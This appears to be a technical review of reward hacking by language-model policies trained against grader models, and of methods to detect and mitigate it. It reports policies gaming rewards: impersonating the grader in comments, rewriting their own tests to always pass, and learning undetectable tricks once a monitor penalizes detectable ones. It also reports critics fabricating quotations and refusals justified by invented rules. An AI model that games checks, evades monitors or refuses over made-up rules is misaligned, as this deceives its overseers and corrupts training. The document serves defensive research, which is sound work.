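TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong responses that the grader accepts. TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct responses that it rejects. Here is an invented example with 100 responses from each of two points in a run:

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 65 | 70 |
| Correct and accepted | 58 | 69 |
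| Wrong but accepted | 9 | 24 |
| Average reward | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| MCC | 0.64 | 0.33 |

The policy's accuracy has risen slightly, so exploitation can't be detected from accuracy alone. But the grader now accepts 26 more responses, 15 of which are wrong. The gap and the MCC can therefore reveal exploitation before quality starts to fall.

A small sample is enough to detect a change this large, but finding the exact peak in quality takes many more labels. With 200 labelled responses at each checkpoint and accuracy near 70%, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so a three-point decline would usually go unnoticed.

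Human ratings are an alternative when no answer key exists, but people make mistakes too. Kenton and colleagues cite work by Wen and others in which training on human feedback produced convincing answers that were wrong.

Many developers also hold back some prompts from training and score the policy on those. This detects memorization, but it can't detect exploitation if the same grader does the scoring. When the policy trained by Kenton and colleagues exploited its grader, its reward kept rising on new problems too. The difference in reward between training problems and new ones was smaller with the grader than with a program that checked answers. The researchers don't know why, but a trick that works on any problem would also raise the reward on new ones.

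### Warning signs that need no labels

In that run, the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the grader. About 90% of its responses contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The grader's visible replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A developer who saves raw verdicts can easily plot their length. With a weaker grader, though, the grader's replies got shorter under every training method tested, including those that resisted exploitation better, so a drop in length is mainly a reason to read some of the policy's responses. The agent that Wang and colleagues built to find planted biases can do part of that reading.

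Another warning sign is an agent passing a question that nobody can honestly pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems in which one language model rewrites prompts to get higher scores from another. In one set of 47 contract-review cases, the reference answer for one case mistakenly required the agent to report the full stop in a standard preamble as a serious violation. Some agents passed all 47 cases because they had found saved copies of the reference answers on the computer. Without access to files, the pass rate was 68.1%.

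Wahi now plants such "canary" cases deliberately. The idea should also work in reinforcement learning with reference answers. A developer could pair some test questions with wrong references and never use those questions for reward. If the grader accepts more and more responses to them, either the references have leaked or the policy has found something that passes regardless of the reference. A canary wouldn't reveal an exploit that adds to a real answer, such as padding.

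### Held-out graders and juries

A held-out grader, used only for checking, is usually the cheapest gold check for open-ended work. It misses any exploit that fools both it and the training grader, as happened when Liu and colleagues trained a policy that invented rules to justify its refusals. An obvious remedy is to take the majority verdict of several graders.

Yang and colleagues tested how much a jury adds. If each vote were right 80% of the time and the votes were independent, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time. But a grader that misjudges a response once tends to misjudge it again. Yang and colleagues describe this with an error correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent votes and 1 for votes that are always right or wrong together. In their model, each item has its own probability q that a vote on it is correct:

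q ~ Beta(p × s, (1 − p) × s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the grader's average accuracy. When ρ is close to 1, q is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so extra votes repeat the first one. For a grader with 80% accuracy, the formula gives these results for a jury of five:

| Error correlation | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% |
| 0.68 | 80.8% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% |

The two higher values are realistic. On LLMBar, the set of deliberately difficult comparisons, correlations between repeated votes from the same model were 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Across all such juries on LLMBar, predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the formula above.

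Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if the jurors' errors were independent. All the jurors used the same prompt, which may be one reason. Before relying on a held-out grader, a developer could check how many of the training grader's known mistakes it repeats.

These correlations come from ordinary responses. Training reinforces responses that the jury passes, so a policy trained against it would tend to exploit errors that most of its members share. The jury could then be even less useful than the correlations suggest.

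### Agreement that falls outside the tuning examples

Before relying on a grader as a gold check, a developer usually compares its scores with human ones. This comparison can be misleading if the developer also used those human scores to tune the grader's prompt. Wahi had a grader rate code quality from 1 to 5 while a second model repeatedly rewrote its instructions. The grader's rating exactly matched the reference rating for 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but with the same prompt it matched for only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

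If the 54 directories included the 15 used for tuning, the grader matched the reference ratings on 12 of those 15 (80%) but only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Overfitting may not explain all of this drop. Senior engineers rated only the 15. The reference ratings for the other 39 came from another language model tuned to imitate the engineers, so the overall 51.9% mostly measures agreement between two models. Fifteen directories is also a very small sample, so the 95% confidence interval around the 80% runs from about 52% to 96%.

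With so few examples, it is hard to tell whether a change to the grader helped. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric left agreement on the full set between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than the original 46.3%. Having the grader write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. Wahi calls this the only reliable gain, but the grader got just three more directories right than it did with the original prompt.

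Wahi's systems optimized prompts instead of training a policy's parameters. Both methods need the same precaution, which is to withhold some human-rated examples from any person or program that adjusts the grader.

### Gradient regularization

A developer who detects exploitation can stop the run, but a change to the training algorithm might let it continue safely with the same grader. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that many exploits are fragile. If the policy changes slightly, a trick that depends on an exact pattern of brackets may stop working, while a sound solution should keep most of its reward. On a plot of reward against the policy's parameters, such exploits would be narrow peaks and sound behaviour would be broad hills.

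The gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the reward fastest, and its size is the steepness of the slope. The sides of a narrow peak are steep, so the method subtracts the gradient's squared size from the objective:

objective = average reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

Computing the effect of this penalty exactly would be expensive, so the program approximates it:

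1. Generate responses, have the grader score them, and compute the usual gradient g₁.
2. Temporarily move the parameters a tiny distance, set by ε, in the direction that lowers the reward.
3. Compute a second gradient g₂ there, using the same responses and scores.
4. Return to the original parameters and update them with g₁ + γ × (g₂ − g₁) / ε.

In the tests with a grader, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the last formula reduces to g₂. On a broad hill the two gradients are almost the same and training proceeds as usual, while near a narrow peak they differ. The method needs no extra grader calls. In one experiment it increased the time for an update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for generating the responses.

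Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, the primary-school word problems. The grader was another Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. It saw the problem, the correct answer and the policy's reasoning, wrote a one-sentence judgment and gave a score from 1 to 5. Without regularization, the policies won high scores with stray brackets and made-up HTML tags. These are the accuracies on test problems after training:

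| Source of reward and method | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Grader, no regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Grader, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Grader, gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Checking program, no regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Checking program, gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Gradient regularization clearly helped, though the grader still gave worse results than the program. The comparison with the KL penalty is less certain because the researchers chose between two learning rates for gradient regularization but didn't tune the penalty's weight for this task. They also repeated only the smaller policy's runs with different random seeds.

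Ackermann and colleagues also found that the gradient grew as exploitation began, which gives developers another warning sign that takes little compute to monitor. Both this sign and gradient regularization depend on exploits being narrow peaks in the reward, and they acknowledge that regularization could favour a broad region where the reward is wrong. The refusals that cited invented rules may be a broad exploit of this kind, since they worked across several graders and prompts and didn't depend on one exact string. The paper's mathematical argument also assumes that the policy's outputs vary continuously and that similar outputs deserve similar rewards, neither of which is strictly true of text.

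### When a KL penalty helps

In the same table, a KL penalty raises the larger policy's accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%. However, when Liu and colleagues tried KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, the policy exploited the grader in much the same way with each of them as it did without a penalty.

The evidence that the penalty helps comes mostly from one policy. For the smaller one, the gain of 3.5 percentage points is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The two experiments also differed in many ways:

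| | Ackermann and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5, 0.5B and 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Grader | Qwen2.5 1.5B, prompted | Qwen3 14B, trained to output only a score |
| Tasks | Primary-school mathematics | Open-ended requests |
| Grader sees a correct answer | Yes | No |
| KL weight | 0.05 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Advantages divided by standard deviation | No | Yes |
| Gold check | Correct final answers | Scores from gpt-oss-120b |

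Both teams tried a penalty weight of 0.05, so the weight alone can't explain their disagreement, but the same weight can have different effects under different algorithms. Ackermann and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, in which the reward's influence weakens as a group's scores become more alike. Ordinary GRPO keeps that influence strong, so a penalty that once balanced the reward can become too weak to matter.

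A KL penalty probably also limits some kinds of exploit more than others, because it is highest for behaviour that was rare at the start. Suppose a policy comes to use a pattern in almost every response. With a weight of 0.05, the penalty is at least 0.05 × ln 10,000, or 0.46, if the pattern originally appeared once in 10,000 responses, and at least 0.05 × ln 50, or 0.20, if it appeared once in 50. Invented HTML tags are presumably rare in normal solutions to word problems. An open-ended grader may reward habits that are already common, such as flattery or extra detail, which the penalty discourages less.

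A KL penalty can fail even when the grader sees a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed into writing "Thought Process:" even though its grader had the reference answer, but their KL weight was only 0.01. A KL penalty can still help on open-ended tasks. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies on general instructions with scalar reward models, and had GPT-4.1 Nano compare each policy's answers with reference responses. Adding a KL penalty raised the rate at which GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the policy's answer from 21.7% to 27.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and from 44.2% to 52.8% for a larger one. They tuned the KL weight and stopped each run early, so these results exclude any late decline.

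The two groups also judged success differently. Ackermann and colleagues compared accuracy at the end of training, while Liu and colleagues looked for a rise and fall in the gold score. A penalty could reduce the damage in a run without preventing the decline. The 55.5% is consistent with this, since the same policy reached 72.4% with the same penalty when a program checked the answers. To isolate the cause, someone would have to train one policy with a range of KL weights, with and without showing the grader the correct answer. Until then, it seems sensible to use the penalty to slow exploitation, since it takes little extra compute, and to keep checking for exploitation.

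### Why penalties can teach hidden exploits

A developer can subtract points whenever a monitor, a program or model that flags bad responses, detects an exploit. This leaves the grader unchanged but makes the monitor part of the reward, so the policy learns from the monitor's mistakes as well as the grader's.

In a small example from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a policy earned 1.0 for correctly answering that a banana is yellow, and a flaw in the reward added 0.1 for an emphatic word. A monitor flagged "actually" but not "indeed", and flagged answers lost 0.5. "A banana is actually yellow" therefore fell from 1.1 to 0.6, while "A banana is indeed yellow" still got 1.1, and the policy learned to write "indeed" every time.

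The same effect appeared in Qwen3-8B, a much larger model, on an arithmetic game. The policy had to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once, and return a solution function and a function to test it. It got full reward if its solution passed its own test, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule about using each number once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor could detect only tests that always pass.

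Without any intervention, the policy used such tests in most of its responses. A penalty eliminated them, but the policy then removed the rule about reusing numbers in about 26% of responses, up from 1.6% before reinforcement learning. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. The monitor would have flagged no cheating, so the developer could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.

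### Confining exploits to removable parameters

Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, uses the monitor to choose which parameters learn from a response, and leaves the reward unchanged:

1. Freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter.
2. Generate responses with both adapters switched on.
3. If the monitor doesn't flag a response, update both adapters. If it does, update only the forget adapter, with twice the usual strength.
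4. Alongside this, train the retain adapter by itself on similar tasks that offer no opportunity to cheat.
5. After training, delete the forget adapter.

Because a flagged response keeps its full reward, evading the monitor doesn't increase the policy's reward. In the arithmetic game, the policy still cheated in up to 38% of responses while both adapters were on. Once the researchers deleted the forget adapter, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. In a version of the game that made cheating impossible, the policy's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers updated both adapters on every response and then deleted one, the policy still cheated in about 22% of responses, so the selective updates were necessary. Two other methods encouraged cheating during training, one with a special prompt and the other by adjusting the model's internal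 activity, and then removed that encouragement. Both reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

Why GRAFT also suppressed tricks that the monitor couldn't detect is less obvious. Ward and colleagues suggest that a policy already earning full reward from a detectable trick gains no extra reward by switching to an undetectable one. In GRPO, an undetected trick that earns the same reward as the rest of its group has an advantage of zero. This can't be the whole explanation, because the method also worked in some small experiments where undetected tricks kept appearing throughout training.

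GRAFT also has drawbacks. If the policy cheats in every response, the retain adapter has no honest solutions to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. In six small test environments, the policy often did worse at the real task with GRAFT than with penalties. In two of them, leaving out step 4 reduced performance on that task almost to zero. Developers may also struggle to find suitable tasks they know have no loopholes.

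The researchers chose settings in which penalties fail, and used simple programs as monitors. In the reinforcement learning experiments, programs also produced the flawed reward, so nobody has shown that GRAFT works when a policy exploits a grader model. A related method might help when a developer can't label any examples. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes using artificial examples to bias one of the two adapters towards cheating at the start, so that it absorbs similar updates later. This suppressed about 63% of the cheating.

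A developer who uses GRAFT should pin the monitor and save its configuration along with the grader's, because the monitor affects what the policy learns from the reward even though it doesn't change the reward itself.

### Training a critic alongside the policy

Debate training helps the grader model without changing it. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, one copy of the policy solved a mathematics problem and another critiqued the solution. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Both roles used the same parameters, so each update trained the model to solve problems and to find mistakes.

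| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Grader alone | 72.6% |
| Grader with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program that checks answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the grader and the checking program. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because it makes it less important to stop training at the right moment. The grader's MCC took much longer to fall, and the solver stopped impersonating the grader.

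Part of this stability could come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Equally slow training without a critic might also have delayed exploitation. The experiments with a weaker grader are somewhat better evidence that the arguments themselves matter. Adding a critique improved both that grader's MCC and the policy's accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critique improved them further.

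The critic can also exploit the grader. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic facing the weaker grader often made up quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. In similar experiments by Wells and others, solutions became more accurate, but critics learned to win with false objections. In those experiments, unlike these, the policy could already solve most of the problems, which Kenton and colleagues think led the researchers to restrict its reasoning artificially.

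Showing the grader two solutions at once led to faster exploitation, and requiring numbered steps lowered the peak accuracy. Adding a critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver was no better than having none. Using known answers to train a critic to persuade the grader of the truth worked only slowly, even though the same model could learn to recognize wrong solutions accurately.

All these experiments used mathematics problems with definite answers. In open-ended work, a grader may be much less able to distinguish a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

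Debate also makes a reward harder to reproduce. The grader's model and prompt template stay fixed, but the critique is part of the grader's input and the critic changes with every update, so the same solution can get a different reward later in the run. The developer needs the exact critique to repeat a score, and the critic's parameters from that point in training to grade a new solution by the same standard.

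## Changing the grader during training

Pinning a grader also preserves its mistakes. In the main runs of *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, each exploited pattern earned between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation set in. A frozen grader keeps giving such rewards for as long as the policy can earn them. A developer can fix the error by changing the grader, but rewards from before and after the change are then based on different standards.

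### Whether reproducibility needs a constant grader

Reproducing a reward means computing the same score again from a saved response. This is possible even if the grader changes during training. If one grader scored steps 1 to 240 and another scored the rest, anyone can recompute every reward, provided that the log shows which configuration scored each response and both graders still run.

*Rubric Dropout* describes a more extreme case, in which the reward depends on a different random set of criteria at every step. The rewards are still reproducible because the program derives its random seed from the prompt's identifier and the step number, so anyone with those two values can work out which criteria counted.

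Rewards are harder to compare across steps when the grader changes, so the run needs a second measure that stays the same. In *Rubric Dropout*, the grader judges every criterion in a single call, so the developer can log the score on the full rubric next to the reward without extra grader calls.

Repeating the whole run is harder still if the changes depend on what the policy does. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe a system called Dynalize that changes its own grading rules. A scalar reward model supplies the main reward. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses and can add one penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller grader then checks every response against the current list:

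reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

The program removes a penalty once none of the sampled responses triggers it.

A list of the penalties and the steps at which each one started and stopped is enough to recompute the rewards in the original run. But a policy trained with another random seed may develop behaviors in a different order, and the old list could then penalize behaviors it never had. To repeat the experiment, a researcher has to rerun the procedure that wrote the penalties, which means pinning GLM 5.2 and its prompt too. The speed of GLM 5.2's replies also matters, because training continues while it works and a slow reply delays the penalty.

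A complete record of the graders and the procedure for changing them seems to be enough for reproducibility. A constant grader is still better for comparing two training methods. If each method triggered its own changes to the grader, the method with the higher reward might not be the better one.

### Blocking one exploit

The smallest change is to add a rule that rejects one known exploit. Lyu and colleagues simulated this in four runs. Each repeated an earlier run with the same starting policy, grader and random seed, except that from the first step onward, a program rejected one pattern. They recorded beforehand which pattern they expected the policy to exploit first.

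In all four runs, the policy exploited a pattern other than the one the researchers had blocked. Exposure (how often the policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the grader accepts it) correctly identified the exploited pattern in three runs, and the false-positive rate alone identified it in none. Two of the three successes are weaker evidence because the policy kept exploiting the same pattern as before. In those runs, the researchers had blocked the pattern the grader accepted most often, which the policy had not been exploiting.

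The other two runs are a better test, because there the researchers blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. Exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 steps later in the other. In one run, the policy exploited the pattern with the highest remaining exposure, as predicted. In the other, text imitating a system message had the highest remaining exposure, but the grader accepted it on only 30% of problems, compared with 26% of the starting policy's responses in general. The formula gives this pattern an average advantage of about 0.09. The policy instead exploited claims of authority that the answer is correct, which the grader accepted 61% of the time and which had an average advantage of about 0.80.

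After blocking an exploit, a developer should measure exposure again on the current policy and check that each leading pattern passes more often than an average response. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples for this, about 5% of the responses in one of their runs.

A block also works less well if it comes late. Zhao and colleagues' collapsed policy wrote "Thought Process:" in 94% of its responses. If a developer blocked that phrase at that point, every response would get 0 in about 61% of groups of eight (0.94⁸), and the policy would learn nothing from those groups. Restoring a checkpoint from before the collapse would probably be quicker.

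Other work suggests that blocking one exploit is rarely enough. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that in tasks based on real regulations, models kept adapting during training after each earlier loophole was removed. Ward and colleagues saw the same pattern on a smaller scale when penalizing one way of cheating at arithmetic led to another way of cheating.

Dynalize keeps adding penalty blocks as the policy develops new habits. Baldo and colleagues trained a policy to reply as a clinical counsellor and tested it on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations. With the reward model alone, the score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by step 200. With the changing penalties, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and scored the benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. However, the gap was slightly larger when Kimi K3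 did the scoring instead, at 3.54 without the penalties and 4.06 with them.

The system found 20 habits in those 200 steps. One was opening a reply with "Okay", which spread to about 60% of replies when nothing penalized it. With Dynalize, it spread in the same way until a penalty covered it. This approach can only react to exploits, so the policy always gets some reward for a new one before it is penalized.

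Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs showing the discovered habits to its original 30,000 and retrained it. Its accuracy on a test set went from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new policy against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the policy's habits were mostly new. This was a scalar reward model, so a retrained grader model might do better, but the result is a reason not to expect one round of corrections to last.

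### Rewarding a random subset of criteria

Dropout changes the reward without anyone having to identify an exploit. At each training step, the program removes a random share of the rubric's criteria but always keeps at least three. The grader applies the same criteria to all responses in a GRPO group, since otherwise their rewards wouldn't be comparable.

*Rubric Dropout* tested this on Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o mini as the grader. The gold check was Claude Sonnet 4.6, applied to separate medical and science benchmarks. These are the average gold scores of the eight-billion-parameter policy between steps 400 and 600:

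| Criteria dropped | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

The paper recommends dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria. In the medical runs, dropping 60% gave a slightly lower score than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science benchmark, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could reliably stop at the peak would gain little from dropout.

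The medical gains may be due to chance. Nearly every result comes from a single run, but the researchers trained the four-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2%, three points above the run without dropout, and the researchers used that result in their main comparison. The other scored 23.1%, no better than without dropout. The largest policy's science gains of 6 to 7 points are harder to attribute to chance.

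The proposed explanation is that dropout makes the reward noisier for responses that rely on a single criterion. Suppose two responses each beat their group's average by 6 points, one by gaining all 6 on a single criterion and the other by gaining 1 point on each of six criteria. If the program drops each criterion half the time, both lead by 3 points on average, but the first response's lead is either 6 or 0, while the second's is usually between 2 and 4. Noise slows learning, so the policy should learn tricks that exploit one criterion more slowly than broad improvements. The paper offers this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

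Dropout usually won't stop a rubric from rewarding answers that say more, because the remaining criteria come from the same list. In the invented rubric for "Why is the sky blue?", a long answer with false statements beat a short, accurate one by 0.90 to 0.50. Dropping four of the seven criteria leaves 35 possible sets of three. The long answer still wins with 30 of them, ties with four and loses with one. In a group with four answers of each kind, the long answers' average advantage would fall only from +1 to about +0.83.

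Near-duplicate criteria also weaken dropout. If three criteria all reward clear organization and the program drops each one 50% of the time, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and policy size. However, the 2.8-point gain is for the medical policy that the researchers trained twice, and it is measured against the weaker of the two ordinary runs. Neither Block Dropout run scored higher than the stronger ordinary run.

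### Repairing rubrics before training

A developer who fixes the rubric before the first step keeps a single standard for the whole run. OpenAI changed its medical grading prompt between runs for a similar purpose, but only after a policy had exploited the old one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the flaws without training a policy at all. Their system, RubricArmor, starts from a rubric that a language model has written and repeats these steps:

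1. An attacker model writes a response that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A grader checks that the response really gets full marks, and another model confirms the defect.
3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The system accepts the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

In one example, a rubric checked only that a response named Paris as the capital of France, so a response that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric also checked for that error. The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

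The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out bad responses.

The researchers then trained three policies with GRPO on 2,000 chatbot requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. This is only indirect evidence about exploitation, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because they infer exploitation from win rates that correct for length and formatting. They didn't track a gold score through training to see whether it eventually fell.

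The attacker also differs from the policy, so it may use its rounds on defects the policy would never produce and miss a habit the policy already has. A developer could reduce this risk by giving the attacker some of the policy's own responses to start from. Either way, the developer can hash the finished rubrics once and keep them fixed, so this method doesn't affect the reward chart.

### Training the grader on the policy's own responses

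A developer can also train a grader to recognize the mistakes of a particular policy. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes how Meta did this in a method called RLLM. The researchers sampled 16 responses per problem from the starting policy, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and had GPT-OSS-120B label each one correct or incorrect. They used 18,774 of these examples to train a 32-billion-parameter grader, then froze it and trained the policy against it on 3,000 mathematics problems without reference answers.

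For comparison, they trained the same grader on responses from other models. The table gives each final policy's average score on five mathematics competitions, and the average without one of them, the 2024 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT):

| How the researchers prepared the grader | All five | Without HMMT 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| Trained on the policy's own responses | 43.4 | 45.9 |
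| Trained on responses from Llama 3.1 8B | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| Trained on responses from Qwen3-8B | 40.4 | 44.6 |

Training the grader on the policy's responses beat training it on another model's, with or without HMMT 2024. Its lead over simply prompting the grader is less certain, because nearly all of it comes from that competition. The grader also needs to be capable enough. When a 1.7-billion-parameter grader trained on its own responses, its accuracy hardly improved, and the policy averaged 37.8, compared with 38.8 for the untrained version. The three trained 32-billion-parameter graders all became more accurate on responses like those they trained on, and Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* attributes the failure of the mismatched ones to poor generalization.

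That explanation implies that even a well-matched grader will become outdated as the policy changes. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect across generations of models. They trained graders to choose between a right and a wrong answer from older, weaker models, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On competition-style mathematics, accuracy fell in all nine combinations of grader and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

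Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by up to 7.6 points. These graders also handled the older answers nearly as well as graders trained on those, with changes between −3.3 and +2.1 points. Developers may not need to train a new grader from scratch. When Singh and colleagues continued training three of the old graders on newer answers, two did about as well on new answers as graders trained from scratch, and the third closed about half the gap.

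Together, these results suggest periodically updating a trained grader with fresh responses from the policy. Neither study tested this during a reinforcement learning run. Singh and colleagues also used ordinary right and wrong answers from different models rather than the exploits of a single policy, and a grader can get better at judging ordinary answers while remaining easy to exploit. An updated grader can also have similar accuracy on old answers but give different verdicts, so each update still starts a new reward series.

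### A log for one change

Suppose a team finds at step 240 that its grader rewards answers that praise themselves, and switches to a retrained version. The team also uses rubric dropout. An entry for the change could look like this:

```
{
  "change": 1,
  "reason": "old grader rewards self-praise",
  "last_step_with_old": 240,
  "first_step_with_new": 241,
  "old": {"revision": "<commit-A>", "config_digest": "<digest-A>"},
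  "new": {"revision": "<commit-B>", "config_digest": "<digest-B>"},
  "policy_checkpoint": "<checkpoint-240>",
  "shared_sample": {
    "digest": "<digest-S>",
    "responses": 400,
    "old_mean": 0.71,
    "new_mean": 0.58
  },
  "criteria_draw": {
    "seed": "SHA256(prompt_id + ':' + step)",
    "share_dropped": 0.5,
    "minimum_kept": 3
  }
}
```

The fingerprinting procedure used at the start of the run also produces the configuration digests here, and someone has to approve the new digest before training continues. The switch happens between two steps so that no GRPO group contains scores from both graders. In some systems the step number isn't enough to identify the grader, because responses wait in a queue. Baldo and colleagues, for example, trained on responses up to eight steps old. Saving the configuration digest with every reward shows which grader produced it.

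The shared sample is eight responses to each of 50 prompts, written by the policy at step 240. Both graders score all 400 responses on the full rubric. The team should also rescore its anchor set, but the anchors may contain no self-praise, so rescoring them could miss the difference that prompted the change. Saving every score as well as the averages lets the team compare the two graders' rankings. If the old grader is a hosted model, the team has to finish scoring with it before the provider shuts it down.

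The seed rule lets anyone draw the same criteria again. It uses SHA-256 because Python's built-in hash function normally gives a different result for the same text each time the program starts, so a restart would change the draw. A new version of the random-number software could also change the draw, so the team should save the list of criteria it used.

### Why the rewards need two charts

Suppose the team later has both graders score responses from three points in the run, using the same prompts and the full rubric:

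| Responses from | Grader used in training | Old grader's score | New grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 120 | Old | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Step 240 | Old | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Step 360 | New | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The new grader's scores for the same responses rise throughout training, and most of the improvement comes after the switch. A single line through the scores from the training graders would rise from 0.60 to 0.71 and then drop to 0.66 after step 240, but only because it joins scores from two different scales.

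Shifting one part of the reward line by a fixed amount to meet the other doesn't correct the whole run, because the gap between the graders depends on how far the exploit has spread. The graders differ by 0.05 at step 120 and by 0.13 at step 240, when self-praise was more common. If the team subtracted 0.13 from all the earlier rewards, step 120 would drop to 0.47 instead of the new grader's 0.55, and the policy would seem to have improved much more between steps 120 and 240 than it did by the new grader's scores.

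The team should plot the two sets of rewards separately, mark the switch, and add a gold check that stays the same throughout. Rescoring saved responses from earlier checkpoints with the new grader also gives a continuous reward curve from a single grader. Any program that acts on the reward must also account for the switch. For example, one that keeps the checkpoint with the highest reward would choose step 240 over step 360 and restore the policy from the point when it praised its own responses most.
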